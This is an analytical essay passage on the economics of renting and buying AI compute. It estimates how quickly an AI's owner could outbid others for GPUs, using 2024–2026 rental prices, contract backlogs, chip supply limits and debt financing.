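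Holding machines back is profitable only for a very large operator. If the elasticity is e, withdrawing 1% of the world's capacity raises the rent by 1/e per cent, and an operator gains only if its share of all machines is greater than e. An operator with 20% of the machines would gain only if the elasticity were below 0.2. The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power could gain at an elasticity of 0.5 if they acted together, but any one of them would then earn more by quietly renting out its own spare machines at the higher price.

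David Cahn, whom Willison quoted in 2024, thought GPU operators would have very little power over prices. They faced more competition than a railway between two cities, because new companies kept entering the business and customers could buy the same hour of computing from any of them. Cahn expected this competition to push rents down towards the cost of running the machines, as it often does with air fares. He was right about 2024, but his argument holds only if the supply of machines grows faster than demand for them.

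By October 2026, sellers of computing power in China had more bargaining power than their tenants. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reports that an operator was asking 132,000 yuan a month for an eight-GPU H200 machine on a five-year contract, about 3% more than a similar offer in the same region. Tenants used to sign such contracts to protect themselves from price changes, but now they mainly want to secure machines. The lowest rent for the six-year-old A100 rose 8.6% in a day, according to the same report. US export controls limit the supply of chips to China, so this market may be tighter than others.

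Rent also depends on the size of the order. Thousands of companies can supply eight GPUs, but very few can supply 100,000 wired together. That may be why Google agreed to pay SpaceX roughly twice the spot rent. If an AI's owner expands by renting large clusters, it will bargain with a handful of operators, each of which knows how much it stands to gain.

### The fall in rents in 2024

H100 rents have already risen and fallen once. *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports that the chip first rented for about $4.70 an hour, then for more than $8 during 2023, when start-ups rushed to train their own models. By the start of 2024, several providers charged about $2.85. In August, customers who needed only a few H100s for days or weeks could rent them for $1 to $2. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives more weight to the large clouds, shows a slower fall, from an average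 of $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $3.91 at the end of 2024 and $2.79 in July 2025.

Cheah attributes the fall to both supply and demand. Chips that customers had ordered in 2023 arrived at least six months late. Meanwhile, free models such as Meta's Llama 3 had become good enough that most start-ups adapted one instead of training their own, which takes far fewer machines. Many of these start-ups had already signed contracts for three to five years, so they rented out the machines they no longer needed at whatever price they could get. The largest developers were also moving from rented clusters to their own. Cheah counted fewer than 50 teams worldwide that still needed 128 or more H100s for training, but more than 50 clusters of that size. He runs a company that rents GPUs to host open-weight models, so he benefits from low rents, but the prices support his account.

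This episode suggests that a high bid doesn't necessarily secure machines for good. The start-ups of 2023 outbid everyone else because they expected future earnings, but they then rented out their surplus machines, which helped to bring the rent down. An AI's owner would do the same if V turned out lower than expected. The resale also shows that a higher bidder can still get machines that are under contract, if the tenant is allowed to sublet them.

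### The rise in rents in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage that developed within about six months, until customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Most observers had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia's new Blackwell generation arrived. In SemiAnalysis's price history, the middle half of rents on longer H100 contracts rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. On-demand H100s were sold out from February, but the composite index stayed close to $2.80, so for some months the shortage appeared mainly as a lack of machines and only partly as higher prices. Customers could be turned away even if they were willing to pay twice the going price.

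Rents rose more clearly after that. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), put the H100 just under $2 in January and close to $3 in early August. Over the same months the newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise, and Akash Network, which sells computing power itself, quotes the August figures from the same index:

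| Chip | Nebius, before October | Nebius, from 1 October | Median advertised price, August | Median advertised price, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $3.38 | $3.92 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $4.47 | $4.61 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $6.22 | $7.99 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | $7.98 | $9.32 |

The median for the A100 was $1.94 in November. The November figures cover only the first days of the month, and the list of providers changes, so small differences mean little. Prices also varied widely between providers, with an H200 costing $2.09 an hour at the cheapest and $13.78 at Microsoft. Chips from before 2020 became cheaper between 2024 and 2026, so demand for AI hasn't raised the price of every kind of chip.

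The steepest increases come from Ornn, a company whose index uses prices that tenants and data centres have actually negotiated, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. Two reports of its October data, both drawing on a post by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, disagree:

| Chip | Change since January in Asianet Newsable | Change since January in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* |
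|---|---|---|
| H200 | +160% | +143% |
| B200 | +120% | +111% |
| H100 | +35% | +54% |
| A100 | up, no figure | +9% |

Asianet Newsable also says that rents were between 9% and 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. The lowest and highest figures in the Russian report are the same, so it may have mistaken one comparison for the other. That mistake can't fully explain the discrepancy, because a rent that has risen by 160% should be more than 160% above a baseline that has been falling since January. The safest reading is that, on Ornn's index, the H100's rent rose by a third to a half and the H200's by about 150%.

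The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. The Russian report says that rents for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23% in the first quarter before they recovered. Tunguz gives Ornn's price for the B200 as $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. If $2.31 was the low point, the January price was about $3, well below Silicon Data's figure of nearly $5. Ornn's index is also more volatile. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide, reports that in May Ornn's H100 price rose to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. An AI's owner planning a budget would judge the risk very differently depending on which index they used.

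It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from the most capable AIs. Tunguz observes that every major model release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 rents. But releases are now so frequent that many jumps would fall near a release by chance. Growing use of many ordinary models, a shortage of electricity for new data centres and late deliveries would also raise rents. Latent.Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* puts the turning point in December 2025 and links it to a general chip shortage and the spread of AI agents.

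The leading laboratories' earnings have so far grown faster than rents. Dwarkesh estimates that Anthropic's margin on running its models probably doubled between 2025 and 2026, while rents for additional machines were rising. Part of that margin may come from older, cheaper contracts. Rents have also risen less than the outbidding argument requires. Most chips rent for 1.1 to 2.5 times their January price, whereas an AI that took three-quarters of a fixed stock of machines would multiply the rent by 4 if e were 1, and by 16 if e were 0.5.

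## How much capacity can change hands, and how soon

An AI's owner can offer twice the going rent and still wait months for machines, because most of them are already working for somebody else. Reachable capacity is the part of the world's computing power that a new buyer could obtain within a stated time at some price. A rough estimate is

R = M × r × f × q

where M is the world's AI hardware in operation, in H100-equivalents, r is the share that owners rent out, f is the share of those rented machines that come free within the stated time, and q is the share of the free machines that suit the AI's work. A high bid can raise f, if tenants agree to leave early. It can also raise r, if owners decide to rent out machines they now use themselves.

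### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but not all of them were running. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The finished servers must then be delivered to a data centre, installed and tested. If it takes three months to get from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six.

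Google owns the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that almost 4 million of these come from Google's own TPUs. Meta owns about 2.3 million. Chinese companies also own some, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count chips smuggled into China, so some chips listed under other owners may actually be there.

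The five leading AI developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38% and 51% of the capacity that was running. Epoch AI thinks the rest went to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, biology and robotics. These are mostly the users an AI's owner would find easiest to outbid.

### What owners keep for themselves

No source gives r directly, so it must be estimated from how each group of owners uses its chips. Google says about half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business. That half includes running Gemini for business customers, so outside tenants get less than half. At the end of 2025, Meta had no cloud business, and SpaceX hadn't yet leased its machines to Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out a lot, but nobody outside the companies knows how much Microsoft and Amazon keep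 for their own use. The remaining owners include neoclouds, which rent out almost everything, and Chinese technology companies, which may rent out much less.

The ownership shares below follow Epoch AI's estimates. Apart from the figures for Google, Meta and SpaceX, the shares that owners keep are guesses.

| Owner | Share of world stock | Kept, generous case | Kept, cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
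| Google | 25% | half | three-fifths |
| Meta | 10% | all | all |
| SpaceX | 4% | all | all |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 36% | 20% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Kept in total | | about 40% | about 60% |

"Generous" means generous to the AI's owner. It leaves 60% of the world's machines for rent, and the cautious case leaves 40%.

### Contracts and backlogs

A backlog is the money customers have committed to pay for services they haven't yet received. CoreWeave (2026) reported a backlog of about $132.5 billion on 30 September 2026, up from $104 billion three months earlier. The company expects to be earning revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion a year by the end of 2026, so the backlog equals more than six years of revenue at that rate.

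Many of the machines needed to fill CoreWeave's backlog don't exist yet, so the backlog doesn't mean that its current machines are booked until 2032. The company had just over 1.7 gigawatts of power in use at the end of September but had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) quotes the short seller Jim Chanos, who calculates that CoreWeave earns $9.2 million a year per megawatt. If all 4.6 gigawatts earned as much, sales would be about $42 billion a year and the backlog would equal a little over three years of sales.

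Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts, which includes large commitments from OpenAI, has an average duration of nearly two and a half years, according to Zacks, and only about a quarter of it will become revenue within 12 months. The backlog covers ordinary cloud services and software as well as AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to when GPUs will become available. Some contracts are longer, such as Nebius's five-year agreement with Meta, which is worth at least $27 billion.

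CoreWeave gives the most direct evidence on f. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that more than 130,000 of its GPUs come off contract in 2027 and about 170,000 in 2028 (reported in 24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For*, 2026). At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, CoreWeave's 1.7 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million GPUs, so 11% of the fleet would come off contract in 2027 and 14% in 2028. If CoreWeave's newer chips need 2 kilowatts each, the fleet is smaller and the shares rise to 15% and 20%.

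Intrator said that customers were competing for these GPUs, which is a weaker claim than the headline that they are "already spoken for." An AI's owner could therefore still win them with a higher bid, but would have to wait until the present contracts ended.

### How contracted machines change hands

Subletting is the fastest way to get a machine that is under contract. If the contract allows it, the tenant can sublet the machine within days or weeks, as start-ups did with their surplus H100s in 2024. The buyer may have to trace a chain of leases to find the company that can agree to this, because Microsoft and others rent out machines that they themselves rent.

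A tenant with an old, cheap contract gains by subletting once the going rate is higher than what it earns from using the capacity itself. The operator gets none of the increase in the rate, so it has a reason to forbid subletting in the next contract.

A buy-out takes longer, probably weeks or months, because the operator, the current tenant and the AI's owner must all agree on who pays whom. The tenant's engineers then need time to move its data and software. If the tenant is a hospital group whose staff use the system every day, the move could take longer than the negotiation.

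Otherwise the AI's owner waits for contracts to expire. If every contract lasted three years and contracts started at an even rate, a third of the machines would come free each year and half within 18 months. But customers signed an unusually large number of contracts during the shortage of 2026, and those on three-year terms will end in 2029. Fewer machines may therefore come free in the next year or two than the average contract length suggests, and CoreWeave's figures show this pattern. A few large leases can end sooner, including Anthropic's with SpaceX, which will allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice.

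### Machines that don't suit the work

Some of the machines that come free won't be much use. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so holding a single copy takes at least 13 H100s, not counting the memory needed to run it. A standard server holds eight, so the model needs at least two servers with a fast link between them. It can't run at a reasonable speed across two servers in different cities. A model a tenth of that size fits on one server, so its owner could use either pair.

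Software also limits which chips a company can use. A company whose AI runs only on Nvidia chips can't quickly move it to Google's TPUs, which make up about a fifth of the world's stock. Anthropic already uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it can bid for almost any capacity.

Security concerns also help keep the leading laboratories off spot machines, as Dwarkesh points out. A developer that publishes its weights has less to protect from theft, though it still has to protect its customers' data. Export controls put most machines in China out of reach of an American developer that won't send its weights there.

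In the estimate that follows, half of the free machines suit the AI's work in the cautious case and four-fifths in the generous one.

### An estimate of reachable capacity

The remaining assumptions concern f. In the cautious case, 1% of rented machines are idle or on short-term contracts, contracts covering 11% expire each year (CoreWeave's rate for 2027), and subletting and buy-outs release another 1% in three months and 3% in a year. In the generous case, 5% are idle or on short-term contracts, a third of contracts expire each year, and subletting and buy-outs release another 2% in three months and 7% in a year.

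| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| In operation, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 12 million | 16 million |
| Rented out | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |
| Comes free within a week | 1% | 5% |
| Comes free within three months | 5% | 15% |
| Comes free within a year | 15% | 45% |
| Suitable | 50% | 80% |
| **Reachable within a week** | **24,000** | **384,000** |
| **Reachable within three months** | **120,000** | **1.2 million** |
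| **Reachable within a year** | **360,000** | **3.5 million** |

The AI's owner could acquire 0.2% to 2.4% of all computing capacity in operation within a week, 1% to 7% within three months and 3% to 22% within a year. These ranges are wide partly because one column uses the low value at every step and the other uses the high value, while the true values are unlikely to all fall at the same end. Both columns also assume that the AI's owner gets every suitable machine that comes free, though in practice the current tenant often renews.

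Even the cautious figures are large for a new company, since 24,000 H100-equivalents would fill a substantial data centre. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding the cautious figure for a year would increase its capacity by a fifth, and adding the generous one would triple it. The stock has grown since then. If it triples during 2026 and the percentages stay the same, all these figures triple too.

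The calculation leaves out machines that owners now use but later give up, which tend to become available in large blocks. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly 2% of the 16 million, and Anthropic got all of it through one lease. If all owners gave up a tenth of the capacity they keep for themselves, and the same proportions of it were suitable, the AI's owner could get access to the equivalent of another 360,000 to 510,000 H100s.

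Without such decisions, the buyer can also never get more than 20% of the machines in the cautious case (40% × 50%) or 48% in the generous case (60% × 80%), however long it waits. The single large buyer in the elasticity calculation, whose AI earned 15 times the starting rent, would want 74%. To get that much, it would have to offer Google and Meta enough rent that they would gain more by giving up their own products' machines than by keeping them. That may be possible, but it would be a different negotiation from outbidding a small renter, such as a film studio that uses a few hundred GPUs.

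### When money isn't enough

In early September 2026, a bidder in China offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per server to rent H100 servers for three months but couldn't get any, according to the data company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). The offer was 18% above the top price of 85,000 yuan for a recent batch of the same servers. SMM called this the first failure of its kind in this round of price rises. Each server has eight GPUs, so the offer came to about 17 yuan per GPU-hour.

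Another customer wanted 16 H100 servers for three months at 90,000 yuan each, 27% more than the offer for a similar order in July. It would take servers in any location and would accept ten H200 servers instead. SMM concludes that whether a deal goes through now depends more on availability than on price.

Its own listings suggest a narrower conclusion, that the bidder couldn't get the machines it wanted, for the short period it wanted, simply by paying more. Four H100 servers were on offer in the Yangtze River Delta at 87,000 yuan a month each, less than the failed bid, but the tenant had to rent them for a year and wait until 27 September. The operator would earn more than a million yuan per server over the year, compared with 300,000 from the three-month bidder. The rent for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, had fallen by about 9% since August, and a cluster of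 158 machines with Huawei's 910C chips was on offer at 66,000 yuan each. The bidder might have found something by committing to a longer lease or accepting a different chip.

CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, for a total of 37.5%. Between the two increases, Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that the company had nothing left to rent. Intrator, its CEO, said in a call quoted by Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity* that by November it had ten times as much "qualified demand" as available capacity through the end of 2027. He was talking to investors who were worried about the company's debts, so he had good reason to make demand sound strong. A customer that needs 10,000 GPUs may also ask five clouds for them, and each will count the full 10,000. Even so, the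 price rises show that CoreWeave didn't have to discount to fill its machines.

The higher prices apply only to new contracts and renewals, so they release few machines from tenants with older contracts.

Empty data-centre space is also scarce, with vacancy near 1% in the main North American markets. In a market with 5,000 megawatts of capacity, that leaves 50 megawatts, enough for about 36,000 GPUs at Colossus 1's power per GPU. That space is probably divided among several buildings. A buyer that already owned 100,000 chips would have to look elsewhere or wait for new construction.

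### New chips outnumber old ones

Chip makers add far more capacity in a year than present tenants could hand over. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, they shipped these amounts:

| Chip maker | H100-equivalents shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |

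The three-month total is about 4.5 million, more than an AI's owner could get from existing tenants in a year, even on a generous estimate. If the stock grows from 20 million to 60 million during 2026, a buyer that got only a tenth of the new machines would have 4 million.

Getting a tenth is difficult, though. Google and Amazon use their own chips or rent them out through their own clouds. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and they order long before delivery. A newcomer with a very profitable AI could offer Nvidia more per chip, but Nvidia would have to disappoint a customer it expects to keep for years. The newcomer might do better to rent the chips from that customer when they arrive.

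The new machines will mostly go to companies that already have many. An established laboratory with long-standing suppliers can therefore use a more capable AI to acquire more hardware sooner than an unknown company with an equally capable AI.

### How fast supply is growing

Dwarkesh estimates that the computing power available for AI triples each year, and divides the growth into three parts:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3

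Better chips contribute the 1.4 and new factories the 1.2. The 1.8 comes from diverting the most advanced wafers, the thin silicon discs on which factories print chips, from phones, laptops and other devices to AI chips.

Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, with 2.7 times as much newly installed as in 2024. A calculation based on spending gives a lower figure. The hyperscalers' spending on data centres and equipment grows by about 70% a year, and chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so growth is about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI treats anything between two and three times as consistent with that. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* gives a rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, but this comes from databases of individual sites that cover only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters. The databases could overstate growth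 because large new sites attract the most attention.

These figures test only the product of Dwarkesh's three numbers. The best comparison for the individual numbers is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which in 2025 predicted growth of about 2.25 times a year. It attributed a factor of 1.35 to better chips, almost the same as Dwarkesh's 1.4, and 1.65 to producing more of them. Dwarkesh's other two factors multiply to 2.16, so the disagreement is about how many chips factories can make. Starting from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would reach about 100 million by the end of 2027 at AI 2027's rate and 180 million at Dwarkesh's.

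Diversion can't continue for long at its present rate. Dwarkesh expects AI's share of N3 wafers, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with its 3-nanometre process, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, an increase of 43%. Taking every remaining phone and laptop chip off N3 would add only another 16%. Once diversion stops, the other two factors would multiply yearly production by about 1.7 (1.4 × 1.2).

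The stock's growth would slow more gradually than production's. If the stock tripled twice to reach 180 million at the end of 2027, and production then grew by a factor of 1.68 each year, the stock would multiply by 2.1 in 2028 and by 1.9 in 2029. An AI's owner that started buying in 2026 would therefore see supply grow much faster than one that started in 2029, though from a much smaller base.

### What a higher price could loosen within a year

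Chip companies add new factories slowly because the factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all of them. Each machine contains mirrors and lasers from specialised suppliers, who would have to expand before ASML could. Dwarkesh expects EUV machines to limit new factories until at least 2030. A chip company that offered ASML double the price might move up the queue, but another company would then get its machine later.

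An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. When prices rise, memory makers can switch some production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, leaving less for phones and laptops, but building a new memory factory takes years. Storage is also scarce enough that CoreWeave has signed a multi-year agreement with Solidigm for priority access to its solid-state drives.

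Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one component. It uses less exotic equipment than EUV lithography, and manufacturers can convert or equip existing buildings for it, so a large order today could lead to more packaged chips in about a year. The extra packaging capacity would be wasted without wafers and memory to package.

Electricity is slow to add because utilities have to build lines and substations, and makers of large transformers and gas turbines have long queues. CoreWeave added more than 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would need over three and a half years to bring the rest of its contracted power into use, or more than two and a half at its average pace for 2026. Builders also have to pay for power equipment well in advance. The Standard's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally, lifts Nvidia* reports that SoftBank lost $3.7 billion on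 non-refundable payments for equipment to power its American data centres.

Permits depend on local politics. According to the same report, several candidates who won in the November 2026 US elections, including in Texas, had campaigned for stricter rules or a moratorium on new data centres. Intrator thinks this could slow the industry but not CoreWeave, because its planned sites already have permits or are under construction. If he's right, those sites have become more valuable, and an AI's owner in a hurry would have reason to look for a company with such a site.

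The lead times here are approximate and vary from one supplier and site to the next.

| Limit | Typical time to add capacity | Effect of a much higher price within a year |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and chip factories | Two to four years or longer | Very little new capacity, but more wafers diverted from other devices |
| High-bandwidth memory | About two years for a new factory | Some switching from ordinary memory |
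| Packaging | About a year | Probably a useful increase |
| Grid power | Two years to more than five | Some generators on site, and some sites bought from other users |
| Permits | Months to years | Almost none, except by buying sites that have them |
| Installation | Weeks to three months | Faster work, and a one-off gain |

Installation is the easiest step to speed up. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 but weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. At the delivery rate of late 2025, if all operators cut six weeks from the time between delivery and use, about 2 million H100-equivalents would start work earlier. The gain would happen only once, and most of it would go to whoever had ordered the chips.

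People have often been wrong about scarcity. Dwarkesh mentions the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. The metals became cheaper because high prices led people to find more and use less, though Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Dwarkesh thinks computing power is harder to expand or replace than metals were. The table supports him over one year, and for chip factories perhaps until 2030. It is less informative about how much computing each piece of work will need by then, which software can change much faster than ASML can build machines.

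Builders may also hesitate to add capacity if they don't expect high prices to last. Analysts at Bernstein warn that CoreWeave will be among the first and hardest hit when the shortage ends. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds yield more than 16%. A company that borrows at such rates will probably build only for tenants that sign multi-year contracts.

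## How earnings and credit become more machines

To get more machines, an AI's owner has to spend its income on rent, deposits or hardware, and the terms of payment determine how fast its fleet can grow. To isolate their effect, suppose that machines are always for sale or rent at today's prices and that V stays the same however many the owner has. Let v = V/P, the income from each dollar of rent.

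### Three ways to grow

An owner that rents by the hour and pays each month's rent from last month's income multiplies its capacity by v every month. At v = 1.1, capacity doubles in 7.3 months. At v = 15, Dwarkesh's ratio for a software engineer, capacity grows from 100 GPUs to a million in 3.4 months.

A long lease takes more cash at the start. If the owner signs for three years and pays a quarter of the total in advance, it puts down nine months' rent for each chip. Suppose this covers the last nine months of the lease. Until then the owner pays full rent, and each chip leaves it v − 1 months' rent every month to spend on deposits for further chips. Capacity multiplies each month by

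1 + (v − 1)/9

At v = 15, capacity grows 2.6-fold a month. At v = 2, it doubles in 6.6 months, compared with one month for hourly rental.

The owner could also buy chips. Telecom Ramblings estimates that a typical GPU project pays for itself in 24 to 30 months. If an operator rents out its chips at the market rate, spends all the income on more chips, and none of them wears out, its fleet doubles in about 17 to 21 months. An AI's owner that uses the chips instead of renting them out earns v times as much from them, so they pay for themselves at least v times as fast.

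| Months to double capacity | v = 1.1 | v = 2 | v = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | 7.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Three-year lease, a quarter in advance | 63 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Purchase | 15–19 | 9–11 | 1.4–1.7 |

A buyer bears the loss when a chip becomes obsolete, while a tenant's payments stop when the lease ends. This reduces the large advantage that buying appears to have at v = 1.1, where a tenant pays almost everything it earns in rent. If an operator lost a sixtieth of its chips each month to breakdowns and obsolescence, it would double its capacity in 28 to 42 months instead of 17 to 21.

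### Actual deposits and late customers

The assumed deposit is close to what CoreWeave has asked for. According to Lockwood's notes on the company, its customers rent a cluster for four years on average and prepay 15% to 25% of the contract. That is 7 to 12 months' rent, so at v = 2 capacity would double in 5 to 9 months.

Some customers now pay much more in advance. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes CoreWeave executives as saying on the November 2026 earnings call that customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the whole contract. An owner that prepays an entire three-year lease pays 36 months' rent per chip upfront and nothing more until the lease ends. Its capacity would double in about 13 months at v = 2 and two months at v = 15.

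Growth also slows if the AI's customers pay late. If three months pass between paying for a GPU-hour and collecting the income from it, an AI that rents by the hour multiplies its capacity by v every three months instead of every month. The 10,000-fold growth at v = 15 then takes 10 months, and doubling at v = 1.1 takes almost two years. With the three-year lease, waiting two more months for payment cuts monthly growth at v = 15 from 2.6-fold to about 1.6-fold.

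The delay can also work in the owner's favour. If customers buy credits in advance and the operator sends its bill at the end of the month, the owner has the money before it owes any rent. The owner could then expand with almost no cash of its own, as fast as it could find customers and machines.

Hardware buyers also wait for delivery. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a new server with Nvidia's B300 chips took 8 to 16 weeks to arrive and required a down payment of 10% to 20%. An owner with $10 million could therefore order up to $100 million of servers, as long as it could get the other $90 million in time. Time spent on installation slows growth more, because the owner has usually paid in full by then. A three-month installation raises the doubling time for purchases at v = 15 from about a month and a half to nearly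 three months.

### What outside money changes

Investors and lenders can pay for machines before the AI has earned enough to pay for them. Suppose a company raises $1 billion by selling new shares, and that renting a GPU costs $3 an hour and buying one costs $40,000. The company could rent about 457,000 GPUs for one month, pay deposits on about 51,000 with the three-year lease, or buy 25,000 outright.

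Selling new shares gives the owner a larger starting fleet but doesn't change v, so an owner with v = 1.1 still grows slowly after spending the money. But an owner that earns nothing yet may have no other way to get a fleet. Investors have offered generous terms to companies that operate AI hardware. The neocloud Fluidstack raised $830 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to *Neoclouds* (measuredai, 2026), so investors got only about a tenth of the company.

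Loans raise the growth rate itself, because the owner pays only part of the price of each new machine. Take chips that would pay for themselves in 24 months and a four-year loan repaid in equal monthly instalments:

| Share of price borrowed | Months to double at 9% interest | Months to double at 16% interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| 70% | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 4.6 |

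The share of the purchase price that lenders will finance matters much more than the interest rate. Raising the interest rate from 9% to 16% on a 70% loan adds one month to the doubling time, while reducing the loan from 90% to 70% adds five months.

Heavy borrowing also makes an owner more vulnerable to a fall in income. If the chips' income fell by a third, an owner who had borrowed 90% of their price at 9% interest would need 13 months to double its fleet instead of four. If income fell by half, it couldn't pay the loan instalments.

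CoreWeave, a real example of this kind of growth, doubled the power it had in use in the first nine months of 2026, which happens to match the 70% row. Its debt rose by $25.9 billion over the same period. It didn't pay for the growth out of profits, since it lost $709 million in the third quarter alone. Fortune (2025) put its total debt at $14 billion in November 2025, when it had also agreed to $34 billion of lease payments on sites not yet in use.

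### Who pays for the chips

An AI's owner can rent more machines without borrowing in its own name. If the owner signs a long take-or-pay contract, which commits it to paying whether or not it uses the chips, the operator renting them out can borrow against that rent. The operator usually sets up a separate company to hold the chips and the contract. Rent goes into that company's account, and the lenders take their instalments first. If the operator defaults, the lenders can take over the company and collect the rent themselves.

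The interest rate depends heavily on who the customer is. In March 2026, CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan, reportedly backed by a contract with Meta, at about 5.9%, or 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. In May, it paid 4.5 points above SOFR on a $3.1 billion loan because the two customers behind that loan had credit ratings below investment grade, the level that rating agencies consider fairly safe. A $2.6 billion loan in August cost CoreWeave 5.5 points above SOFR. The customer contracts behind that loan last three years on average, but the loan lasts about five, so the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers.

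Chip makers and cloud companies also lend money or guarantee payments to help sell their products. Fluidstack leases buildings and operates machines in them for Anthropic. At one site in New York State, Google has guaranteed $3.2 billion of the lease so that the landlord can borrow to build. Google has an interest in seeing the site finished because Anthropic uses its chips and because it owns about 14% of Anthropic.

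Nvidia has guaranteed up to $860 million in rent for a site where the neocloud Nscale plans to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips. It has also promised to rent $6.3 billion of computing power from CoreWeave by 2032, including capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, CoreWeave owed its hardware suppliers $6.9 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $4.2 billion in June.

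The largest of these arrangements directly finances chips for an AI developer, Anthropic. According to measuredai, lenders led by the investment firm Apollo are providing about $35 billion to buy Google's TPUs. A separate company will own the chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom, which supplies them, has promised to support part of the debt. Anthropic can therefore use the chips without first earning or raising $35 billion, but its growth still depends on lenders believing that it can pay the rent.

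### What lenders require

*Financing Small AI Data Centers* (gasteizresearch, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that lenders first want to know who has agreed to rent the machines. Without such a tenant, some loans secured on GPUs cost 12% to 15% a year, and the article suggests that a creditworthy tenant could bring that down to about 7%. Most large lenders won't finance machines that an operator plans to rent out by the hour. This makes hourly rental less useful for fast growth than the earlier calculation suggests, because operators find it hard to borrow for more machines to rent out this way.

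A profitable tenant isn't necessarily creditworthy. Burch and Margulies explain that lenders look beyond the operator to its customer's finances, so a $100 million equipment loan is easy to get if the tenant is a Fortune 500 company and hard if it is a new start-up. Margulies has a commercial interest in GPU loans, but CoreWeave's loan agreements support the point. According to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), one loan advances 90% against contracts reportedly with Microsoft and 75% against contracts reportedly with OpenAI. The same machines therefore need two and a half times as much money from other sources if the tenant is OpenAI.

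Lenders also want a margin of safety. Two of CoreWeave's older loans require contract income of about 1.4 times the remaining payments. A 90% loan over four years, on chips that pay for themselves in 30 months, would pass that test at 9% interest, because income would be 1.49 times the payments. At 16% the ratio would be 1.31, so the operator would have to borrow less. Higher rates can therefore slow growth both by raising an operator's payments and by reducing how much it can borrow.

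A small newcomer may not get started. Customers want to see installed chips before they sign a contract, and lenders want that contract before they pay for the chips. An AI's owner could build its own data centre and be its own customer, but then the lender's only assurance would be the AI's future earnings. The lender would probably want to see a record of earnings first, even if v was very high.

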